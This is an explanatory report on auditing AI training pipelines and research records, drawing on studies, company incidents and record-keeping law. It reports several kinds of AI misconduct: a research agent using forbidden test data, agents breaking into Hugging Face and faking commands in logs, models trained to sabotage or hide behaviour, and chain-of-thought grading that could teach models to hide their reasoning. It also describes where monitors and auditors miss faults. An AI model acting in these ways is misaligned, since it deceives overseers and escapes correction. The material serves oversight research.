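Luo and colleagues also report F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of faults that the auditor flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With logs and code, recall was 78.3% and precision was about 72%, which gives an F1 of 0.75. With the paper alone, F1 was 0.48. An auditor who flagged every project would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.67, so the result with logs and code is only 0.08 higher than flagging everything.

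Two of the faults, leaked test data and misleading measures, rarely occurred naturally, so Luo and colleagues inserted them. To create a leak, for example, they changed a project's code so that the training set included the test set, then edited the logs to match. Logs and code raised accuracy by 34.5 and 24.5 points for these two faults, compared with 15 and 16.5 for the other two. Inserted faults may leave clearer signs, or a leak may be easier to see in code than a poor choice of benchmark.

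The paper gives p-values below one in ten million for all four faults, but the accuracies it reports suggest values closer to 0.002 for benchmark choice and 0.001 for selection by test score. Those values are much weaker evidence, though such results would still be unlikely to arise by chance.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice, because probably fewer than half of real pipelines are faulty. If 10 of 100 pipelines had a fault, this auditor would flag about 8 of them and 27 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be right. Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, and newer models would probably do better. Luo and colleagues don't report separate results for logs and code, so it isn't clear which helped more.

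### Fifty claims from three systems

*DiscoveryAgent*, by Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, compares the different kinds of record left by three AI systems that had each built a program to classify stars that vary in brightness. The researchers' own system, also called DiscoveryAgent, saves a checkpoint after every request to one of its helper agents and labels each version of the code with the matching request. Kosmos, a commercial system, supplied 50 bundles of notebooks, transcripts and files. A general coding agent left one large folder of logs, code and results with no fixed structure.

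The test had four steps:

1. The researchers took 50 claims from each system's final report.
2. They had Claude models alter 25 of the claims, for example by improving a number, removing a caveat or describing a validation that never happened.
3. An auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared all 50 claims with the system's records and labelled each one supported, misrepresented or uncertain.
4. The researchers counted only "misrepresented" as a detection, and repeated the test with five different sets of altered claims.

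With DiscoveryAgent's records, the auditor had an F1 of 0.965, about what it would get by catching 24 of the 25 altered claims with one false alarm. Scores were lower with the other two systems' records, and weaker models scored lower still on those records. With DiscoveryAgent's records, the weaker models did almost as well as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The researchers also ran a negative control in which the auditor had only the reports, to check whether the records were the reason for its success. Its F1 in the control was 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. A score of 0.268 corresponds to catching only four or five of the 25 altered claims.

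In several cases the auditor had the evidence and still missed the error:

| Altered claim | Audits that caught it | Where the evidence was |
|---|---|---|
| Kosmos: share of stars with data in one colour band raised from 44.3% to 58.7% | 3 of 6 | In a separate output that the data summary only pointed to |
| Kosmos: rate of confusing two rare types of star lowered from 43% to 34% | 5 of 9 | Inside a notebook's output, not in the main results table |
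| Coding agent: scores for rare types of star inflated | 7 of 9 | In several summaries that mixed results from different model versions |
| Coding agent: warning removed about using one validation set for both choosing and scoring the model | 0 of 3 | Spread over separate experiments |

Candidate 17's record could cause the same problem. If one summary reported the 71% from the lenient scoring program, another reported the 66% from the strict one, and neither named the program used, an auditor could read both without noticing anything wrong.

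The comparison between systems covers only one task, and the developers of the winning system ran it. The three reports also made different claims, so DiscoveryAgent's altered claims might have been easier to catch. Queen and colleagues had other language models rate the difficulty of each alteration without being shown which system it came from, and DiscoveryAgent kept its advantage after the researchers adjusted for these ratings. The large drop in the control is more convincing because the reports, alterations and auditor all stayed the same.

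### People with and without an AI assistant

Queen and colleagues also tested human reviewers. They used a paper about another DiscoveryAgent project, which predicted how mutations change what a protein does. Language models proposed 75 errors to insert, and the researchers dropped the duplicates, the easiest errors and the nearly impossible ones, leaving 36. They randomly divided eight people into two groups of four and gave each person an hour to review the paper.

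One group had the paper and the code and could search the code by keyword, but was not allowed to use AI tools. The other group also had DiscoveryAgent's checkpoints and an audit agent, an AI assistant that could read all the files and answer questions about them.

| | Paper and code, no AI | Paper, code, checkpoints and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings in total | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched an inserted error | 1 | 14 |
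| Different inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.5 |

According to the paper's abstract, the audit agents helped people find 14 times as many valid errors. The group without AI had only one match, so one more would have halved that ratio. There are 70 ways to split eight people into two groups of four, so even if everyone in one group had beaten everyone in the other, the p-value would be 2/70, or about 0.03. The people with the audit agent missed about 90% of the inserted errors on average. Some of the other 39 findings may have been real faults in the paper, but the scoring counted only inserted ones.

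The experiment can't separate the effect of the records from that of the AI assistant, because one group had both and the other had neither. Two more groups would be needed:

| | No AI assistant | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Paper and code | 1 of 21 findings matched | Not tested |
| Paper, code and checkpoints | Not tested | 14 of 33 findings matched |

An assistant with only the paper and code might have found many of the same errors, since some of them contradicted the code. The test with 50 claims doesn't rule this out either, because its control removed both the code and the logs. For candidate 17, there is therefore good evidence for giving an auditor everything, but little evidence on how much checkpoints and logs add once the auditor has the code and an AI assistant.

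In one session, the assistant wrongly reported a numerical error in the paper. When the participant pointed to a figure that supported the original number, the assistant worked out that the two numbers measured different things and withdrew its claim. Someone who trusted it completely would have reported a fault that didn't exist.

### A real leak of test data

The protein project also had a fault that nobody had inserted. Its developers had told DiscoveryAgent to avoid the test data, but it downloaded and used some anyway. An audit agent noticed that the system was using saved predictions, traced them to the download and identified the round of research in which it happened.

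DiscoveryAgent had saved its state after every round, so the researchers could go back to the end of round 5, before the leak. They blocked websites known to host the test results, restricted the system's access to files, and restarted from round 6. Further audits found no more access to test data. If the researchers had recorded only the final model and its score, they might not have noticed the leak, and fixing it would have meant starting again.

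Audits of a genetics project run by the same system found a different kind of mistake. In round 3, the system had treated genes as members of the same family because their names began with the same letters, such as "CD". This made the round's conclusion unreliable. The record described the method accurately, but an auditor needs to know some biology to see that the method is wrong. Similarly, an auditor who didn't know the current refund policy could read every policy question in data mix 17 and miss the outdated rule.

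### Audits for hidden behaviour

Some experiments start with a finished model instead of a research paper, which is closer to an auditor's position after customers complain. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. This fits the idea that training records help, but only one team lacked access. The three successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

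Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested the training data separately. An AI auditor examined eight models that had been made harmful by fine-tuning and five harmless ones, 20 times each with every set of tools. The researchers then set the alarm threshold to allow either 1% or 5% false alarms:

| What the auditor could use | Harmful models detected, 1% false alarms | Harmful models detected, 5% false alarms |
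|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model and its parent | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Both | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| All tools, including safety tests and summaries of the data | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The figures in the 1% column are uncertain because they depend on a single false alarm in only 100 audits of harmless models. Another set of tools detected 4.2% at that threshold and 59.5% at the other. Still, training data was much more effective than questions in both columns. Auditors used it mainly to decide what to ask. An auditor of candidate 17 who has seen a refund rule in the data can ask the model about refunds instead of guessing which topic to try. Reading the fine-tuning data helped less when it consisted of number sequences from a harmful teacher, as the work on subliminal learning would predict.

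More evidence doesn't always help an auditor. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with a total of 14 hidden behaviours and taught the models not to admit to them. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each model. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts by chatting with the model, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which had a helper model write many different texts for the target to continue. When it had access to summaries and transcripts from another automated audit, its success rate fell to 30.9%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes used a tool too little, couldn't separate useful evidence from noise, or had the evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small and fairly old model, so a current one might use the same tools better.

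Summaries can also omit evidence that an auditor has already found. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind audit of five models, three of which Anthropic had trained to sabotage its work. An audit agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model, along with scores and summaries. A researcher who read the most suspicious conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

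The agent almost always flagged the sabotage when it summarised individual conversations, but the flags disappeared when it combined thousands of summaries into one report. In a summary of candidate 17's weekend, one command that loaded test questions could likewise be lost among thousands of ordinary ones, so the auditor should read the most suspicious entries as well as the overall summary. The sabotage in this test was also fairly easy to recognise, because Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the models to hide it.

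### Inserted and real faults

Researchers insert faults so that they know how many there are to find, but inserted faults may be easier to find than real ones. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tested 22 language models on 92 real mismatches between papers and their code, collected from bug reports and attempts to reproduce the papers, and on 543 mismatches that GPT-5 inserted. The best model found 46.7% of the real mismatches. GPT-5 had the best result on the inserted ones, 70.0%, but it may have had an advantage because it had written them.

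Omissions from the paper, like the missing quality model Q on candidate 17's card, were the hardest to find. The auditor has to decide whether each unmentioned step in the code was important enough to report. The models also did worse on longer inputs. The median paper and its code came to about 57,000 tokens, far less than a weekend of full traces.

Giving the leading models only the code, without the paper, lowered their success on real mismatches by 19 points on average. An auditor therefore needs both the company's claims about candidate 17 and the record behind them.

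Studies of real faults usually can't measure how many the auditors missed. *FARS* (2026) reports that human reviewers compared AI-written papers with their code, logs and raw outputs, and found untraceable numbers and mismatches with the code that ordinary peer reviewers couldn't have seen. It says the most serious faults were reliably caught, but nobody can check that without a complete list of faults. In *YouRA* (2026), people checked 270 faults that an AI auditor had flagged in AI-written papers and confirmed 203 (75%). The confirmed share ranged from 90% for invented methods to 52% for nonexistent citations. These figures measure the auditor's precision but not its recall.

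False alarms also depend on what the auditor thinks the work is for. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested auditors on defects that arose naturally when a model wrote scientific code. In one setting, an auditor flagged 87.7% of the defective code but also 68.7% of the correct code. It sometimes objected that one step of a program didn't solve the whole problem, though that step was never meant to. A lineage record should therefore state the purpose of each script as well as its hash.

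Using several auditors helps less if they are built on similar models. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a finding that a panel of nine model judges can be worth only about two independent votes. A company that can afford three audits of candidate 17 should use models from different developers or have a person do one of the audits.

Auditors have trouble finding deliberate faults even with extensive records. In *Research sabotage in ML codebases*, the best AI auditor had the paper, code and experiment results, and located the fault on its first guess 42% of the time. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports similar difficulty with full transcripts.

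The biggest gap in the evidence concerns false records. Queen and colleagues altered the reports and left the records alone, so the truth was always there to find. Luo and colleagues did edit some logs, but only to make them match the altered code. Neither experiment tested an auditor whose records were wrong. For candidate 17, the evidence covers some faults much better than others:

| Fault | What the experiments tested |
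|---|---|
| The card gives 76%, but the score file gives 71% | Many cases like this, with high detection rates when the records were well organised |
| The card doesn't mention quality model Q | Some similar omissions, which auditors often missed |
| The log names the strict scoring program, but the pipeline used the lenient one | No false logs |
| The test's answer key contains the outdated refund rule, and every record agrees with it | Almost nothing, apart from a few real mistakes such as the gene families |

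A more realistic test would insert the fault before the pipeline runs. An experimenter could add an outdated refund rule to the training data of 20 of the 40 candidates, let the pipeline write its own records, and divide the auditors into four groups, with or without the records and with or without AI assistance. Some runs could use a scoring program that always prints the same score, so that their logs would accurately record a false result. Hiring enough skilled auditors would probably cost far more than the training.

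## Investigations that traced a fault through training records

OpenAI and Anthropic have both had to search their training records for faults that nobody had deliberately inserted. Their models were far larger than candidate 17, and the investigators were mostly the companies' own staff. The public accounts leave out a lot, but one covers the whole path from symptom to cause.

The faults all arose in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program called a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward, and one attempt is an episode. A large run can have many graders, each rewarding something different, so the lineage record has to cover the graders as well as the data.

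### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, users complained that OpenAI's new model GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and the company began checking the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of the model's metaphors and asked colleagues to include them in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT since the model's release and "gremlin" 52% more common, though neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

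The habit got worse with GPT-5.4, released a few months later. This time OpenAI looked at which personality users had chosen in ChatGPT's settings. The Nerdy personality, which came with instructions to be playful and undercut pretension, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Mentions of goblins were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

The instructions explained part of this difference, but not why mentions of goblins seemed to increase from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected the training, so it used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other outputs for the same task. Comparing within a task matters because a grader might give high scores to fantasy stories, where goblins are common, without favouring the word itself. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy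 personality stood out because, in 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to be higher for outputs that mentioned these creatures.

Even a slight preference can have a large effect, because training applies it over and over. If each update raised the odds of a goblin by 1%, 400 updates would multiply them by more than 50.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet other users were getting goblins too. When the company tracked mentions of the creatures during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. The habit could also have spread through reused data, because OpenAI fine-tunes models on some of the outputs that models produce during reinforcement learning. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, the next model, found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls,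 ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so deleting every example that mentioned an animal would have removed good data.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy setting, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress them. A simple word search could find the goblins once somebody knew which words to look for, unlike the owl preference in the subliminal learning experiments, which passed through lists of numbers that looked normal.

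Nerdy ended about four months after the first count, but OpenAI doesn't say how long the search took. It also doesn't report training a model without the reward or without the reused outputs, so it's unclear how much each contributed to GPT-5.5's habit.

The search depended on details that a short lineage record would omit. If OpenAI had saved only a total score for each output, Codex would have had trouble singling out one reward. A company that uses reinforcement learning should therefore save at least a sample of outputs, with the task, the instructions and each grader's score. It should also label every reused output with the run that produced it.

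### Graders that saw the reasoning

Developers read a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, to catch misbehaviour. Suppose a coding model writes that it will fake a test result, and then does so. A grader that sees only the code might give it full marks. A grader that also sees the reasoning would give it a low score, but the model can then raise its score either by not cheating or by not writing about it. Developers try to hide the reasoning from graders because the second option removes the evidence while the cheating continues.

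In 2026 OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally broken the rule against giving graders access to a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning. It had built a system to detect such graders, and a scan of past training runs found some. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw OpenAI's account in draft. Its *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses two of the affected models, GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, these graders scored 1.5% of episodes, but it's unclear whether that is a share of all its reinforcement learning or of only one part.

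The scan established which runs had the fault, but not whether the models had learned to hide anything. OpenAI looked for an effect in four ways:

| Test | Result | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare graders that see the reasoning with graders that don't | They agreed about as often as two graders without the reasoning and with slightly different prompts | An effect smaller than this ordinary disagreement |
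| Measure how much the reasoning reveals at different points in the affected training | Fairly constant | Changes that the measure doesn't cover |
| Train GPT-5.4 Instant again | No effect on the same measure | Any effect on GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI didn't retrain |
| Let graders see the reasoning in separate experiments | No substantial change in the properties studied | Properties that nobody studied |

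All but one of the separate experiments had more episodes open to this pressure than any of the released models did. Redwood Research found that evidence compelling for the properties OpenAI had studied, but warned that other properties, such as rare mentions of bad intentions, might change faster.

The comparison of graders can miss small effects. If two ordinary graders disagree on 3% of episodes, the comparison can't detect an extra 1% that comes from seeing the reasoning. If the whole run had ten trillion tokens, as Redwood Research supposes, the affected episodes would contain 150 billion tokens, and a 1% effect would involve 1.5 billion of them.

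The review gives a hypothetical example of what all this evidence could have missed. In 0.1% of the affected episodes, the model writes that it wants power, and the grader lowers its score only in those episodes. The model learns to leave such statements out, but the rest of its reasoning doesn't change, so OpenAI's measure stays constant. These episodes would make up 0.0015% of the total. The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error. The error matters a little, because the review then argues that even this fraction could be more reinforcement learning than almost any published experiment on the subject has used.

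OpenAI could check this example against its own records. If the model originally made such statements in 0.1% of affected episodes, reading 3,000 affected episodes from early in the run would give a 95% chance of finding at least one such statement. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought the scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

Redwood Research judged that the tests removed about 80% of the extra concern that the discovery had caused. It put the chance that the training had suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals, or of something similarly worrying, at perhaps 3%. OpenAI answered the reviewer's most important questions by adding to its account, but it left out how much reinforcement learning it had done, which is commercially sensitive. Without that number, outsiders can't work out how strong the pressure on the model was. Redwood also said that the evidence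 wouldn't convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

### Anthropic's repeated errors

Anthropic had already reported similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three. In the most recent, a technical error let graders see the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing. A separate, earlier error affected less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. The third case, Opus 4, seems to have come from a misunderstanding, because Anthropic hadn't been clear about whether it wanted to keep the reasoning from graders.

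Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after it found the small error in Opus 4.6. Reading 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received would, it says, probably have exposed the 8% error. Simple probability supports this, and it also shows where the method stops working:

| Model | Episodes affected | Chance that 100 random episodes include one | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
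|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% | Over 99.9% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, earlier error | Under 0.01% | Under 1% | About 30,000 or more |

The person reading the examples also has to know that the reasoning shouldn't be there, so the lineage record should state what each grader is allowed to see. The smallest error was concentrated near the end of training, when it may have had more influence on the model, so that part is worth sampling separately.

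Redwood Research also suggests a test that doesn't require reading. A program changes only the reasoning in an episode and runs the grader again. If the score changes by more than it normally varies, the grader's input probably includes the reasoning. Redwood estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken one person a few hours, and that setting up a process to catch most such errors should have taken a couple of weeks. These are rough guesses, since Redwood calls its account of what went wrong inside Anthropic wild speculation.

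Redwood Research doesn't treat these incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because the company's risk report doesn't rely much on the models' reasoning. Redwood suspects that Claude models reveal less of their thinking than OpenAI's models do, and that these errors aren't the main reason.

The same article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of this pressure, but OpenAI's scan later found that it hadn't. Even specialists in this problem couldn't detect the fault from outside, and finding it required the company's records.

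### From an affected run to its effects

OpenAI investigated the goblins by starting from a visible habit and working back to a reward. When investigating the exposed reasoning, the companies already knew the cause and had to look for an effect that might not exist. Their records were much better suited to finding a cause, because they describe only the training that took place. Measuring an effect requires running different training for comparison.

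OpenAI made such a comparison for GPT-5.4 Instant but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, perhaps because of the cost. A run for candidate 17 costs at most $30, so cost would not prevent the comparison.

In both kinds of case, the fault affected the next model before the company had fixed it. GPT-5.5 was in training while the cause of the goblins was still unknown, and the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 also affected Mythos Preview. An automated pipeline could make this much worse. If candidate 17's company had built each weekend's release on the last one, about four more generations would have existed by the time customers complained. Redwood Research is also concerned that models trained on the outputs of earlier ones could inherit reasoning that reveals less. A word search can't detect what is missing from the reasoning the way it can detect mentions of goblins.

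### What outside investigators received

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI let outside researchers examine the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. OpenAI first supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It provided the broader set after the investigators pointed out how incomplete the first one was.

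To check how complete the final set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated that the set covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An auditor could test a lineage record the same way, by picking random model files from the company's storage and looking in the record for the runs that produced them.

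The records couldn't settle some questions. Agents had faked some of the commands in at least 7% of the transcripts. METR found only small, obvious fakes but couldn't rule out that agents had altered the logs afterwards. According to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator rights on the computers hosting the message board by 19 July, and OpenAI made its copy on 20 July. The investigators also couldn't question the main model involved, and earlier incidents during training were outside the agreed scope. The transcripts therefore covered what the agents did, but not how their training had made them likely to do it.

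The news site The Decoder reports that METR has since said outside investigators need to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For a more thorough investigation, METR would also like experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes, as candidate 17's auditor did with the policy questions.

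METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

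Anthropic shared a private version of its August risk report with METR, and this access let METR disagree with the company on an important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

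Readers can't repeat the November assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR had secured the right to disclose whether redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which shows roughly what is missing. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't tell whether they would have interpreted it differently.

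On 27 November, a committee of the British House of Commons wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White refused to give the committee the unredacted report but accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

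Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day in a letter with the same title. Byrne argued that having a good reason not to publish something does not justify keeping it from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, but did not invoke any legal power to demand one.

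## Laws that require records

The Commons committee could only ask Anthropic for the unredacted report. A regulator with a legal right to inspect a company's files is better placed, provided the company kept them. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to keep records and gives regulators the power to see them, but its most detailed record-keeping requirements haven't taken effect yet.

Duties under the EU AI Act depend on what an AI system is for. A system is high-risk if it is used for a sensitive purpose listed in the Act, such as screening job applications, or if it forms part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. General-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have separate rules. The provider is the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name.

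| Rule | Who must keep what | For how long | Who may see it | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems: technical documentation | Provider: how it built and tested the system | 10 years after release | Authorities and official assessors | No; from 2 December 2027 (listed uses) or 2 August 2028 (products) |
| EU, high-risk systems: logs | Provider: automatic logs under its control | At least six months | Authorities | No; same dates |
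| EU, general-purpose models: technical documentation | Provider: how it trained and tested the model | Article 53 sets no period | Authorities on request; companies that build on the model get a separate version | Yes; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| EU, general-purpose models: training-data summary | Provider: a summary of the training content | Article 53 sets no period | Everyone | Yes; same exception |
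| California, frontier models | Developer: safety documents, and the full text of anything it redacts | Five years for redacted text | Everyone, except for the redacted parts | Yes |
| US drug regulation, 21 CFR Part 11 | Companies with electronic records that drug rules require: a trail of every change | As long as the records themselves | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Yes |

### High-risk systems in the EU

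Technical documentation covers how the provider made a system, unlike logs, which record what the system did in use. *Annex IV*, on the European Commission's site, lists the required contents, including the system's purpose, its software versions and its relation to previous versions. The provider must also describe the development steps, any pre-trained models used, the origin of the training data and the reasons for the main design choices, and include signed and dated test reports.

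An auditor could learn much of what they want to know about a model's inputs, training and ancestry from the required documentation. The rule for selecting a model might count as a design choice, but the list of required contents doesn't mention rejected candidates. Providers don't have to include content hashes either, so they could comply with a description that fits several versions of a dataset. Smaller companies can use a simplified form, which official assessors have to accept.

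*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that the provider can notice risks and monitor the system in use. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, the logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors aren't enough, because many serious failures come from confusion about who was supposed to do or check what.

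Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* gives a ten-year retention period for documentation, and Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* gives a six-month minimum for logs. If a complaint arrived after seven months, an auditor might have a full account of the training but no log of the answer that caused the complaint.

Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities. Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A hiring tool released in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without these records. An automated pipeline might release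 a newly fine-tuned version every weekend, and the regulation doesn't specify how much retraining counts as a significant change.

Customer support isn't on the list of sensitive uses, so none of these duties would apply to candidate 17, even in 2028. If the company sold candidate 31 as a tool for sorting job applications, it would have all of these duties from December 2027. The company would also need a written agreement with the supplier of base model B about the information and technical access it needs to comply.

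### General-purpose models in the EU

Base model B is more likely than candidate 17 to be legally required to keep records today. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition, requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document the model's training, testing and evaluation results. According to Better Regulation's *Annex XI* (2024), this documentation must include details such as the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of weights and licence. It must also describe the training methods, the origin and filtering of the data, and the computing power and energy used.

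The provider must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. Candidate 17's company could use this information to fill part of the gap left by B's missing attestation. But these documentation duties don't apply if B's provider released B under a free licence and made its weights and certain other information public, unless B is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. The provider would still have to publish the training-data summary, which follows an official template. A summary can show which kinds of source a provider used, but it can't identify data mix 17 as precisely as hash c07d does.

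The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that fine-tuning makes a company the provider of a new general-purpose model only in exceptional cases. The Commission's guidelines set the usual threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Candidate 17's run processed about 21 million tokens. If B's training used a trillion tokens, the run used about 0.002% of the original computing power, and all 40 runs together used less than 0.1%. The company therefore wouldn't have to publish a summary of its support chats.

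### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model and restrict its sale. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, normally whichever is higher.

The European Commission's AI Office also supervises AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company, with some exceptions, and AI systems built into very large online platforms. The EU's 2026 regulation lets the AI Office enter company premises, copy records, question staff, appoint independent auditors and order a company to keep data. A company that refuses an inspection can face a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or about €274,000 for a company with €2 billion in annual turnover.

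National authorities would be responsible for Candidate 17's application, because B comes from another organisation. Whichever authority is in charge, an order to keep data works only if it arrives before a routine clean-up job deletes the files.

### Discarded and internal models

The Act doesn't require the company to keep the 39 discarded candidates, their scores or any other records about them. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains that research, development and prototyping before release are outside the Act. An indirect exception would apply if candidate 22 generated training data for a high-risk system, because that system's documentation would have to describe where the data came from.

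The exemption for work before release doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, according to the text of Article 2 reproduced by DATUREX. If the company tried a hiring tool on real applicants before choosing a winner, the exemption wouldn't cover that trial.

The Act is less clear about models that a company uses internally but never releases. Suppose an AI laboratory has an unreleased model that designs and runs experiments for its successors. The laboratory could argue that this is all research and development before release. The counterargument is that the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes a company's own use, so the exemption ends once staff start using the system for its intended purpose.

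A separate exemption covers systems and models that a company develops and puts into service only for scientific research and development. The laboratory could rely on this exemption even after internal use begins, but probably not if the same model also wrote code for a commercial product. The Act's preamble, quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, separately exempts product-oriented research, but only until release or first use. This suggests that "scientific" research doesn't include everything a commercial laboratory does. According to the FAQ, the Act can also apply to a general-purpose model that hasn't been publicly released if a company uses it in processes essential to a product or service for others, or in ways that affect people's rights in the EU.

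The narrower reading of the exemptions fits the text better for a model in daily use. Under either reading, it is unclear whether the exemptions apply to a model used only to develop other models, which is the kind of model for which lineage records would be most useful.

### California and US banks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, including the training of any parent model. A common estimate is six operations per weight per token, which gives

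6 × (4 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × 10<sup>12</sup> = 2.4 × 10<sup>22</sup>

for B, if it was trained on a trillion tokens. Candidate 17's own run hardly changes the total, which is about 4,000 times too small.

California requires developers of covered models to publish a report with each new model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety procedures and summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law therefore covers some unreleased models, but it requires developers to report only the risks of those models, not their training data or discarded versions. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can.

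US banks had an earlier and broader standard. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance that asked banks to document each model well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked, what assumptions it relied on and where it failed. It also asked for an inventory of models, including those under development or recently retired. Discarded candidates would fit into such an inventory more easily than into the EU's documentation. However, the guidance wasn't law and set no fixed retention period.

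### Electronic records in drug regulation

When a drug company tests a batch of tablets, FDA rules require it to keep the results. If it keeps them electronically, it must also follow 21 CFR Part 11, which dates from 1997. eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* requires systems to which the company controls access to have secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that independently record when operators create, modify or delete records.

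Suppose a technician changes a purity result. The trail could look like this, with invented values:

| Time | User | Action | Earlier value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:05 | Technician 4 | Create | None | 97.1% |
| Monday 16:40 | Technician 4 | Modify | 97.1% | 99.1% |

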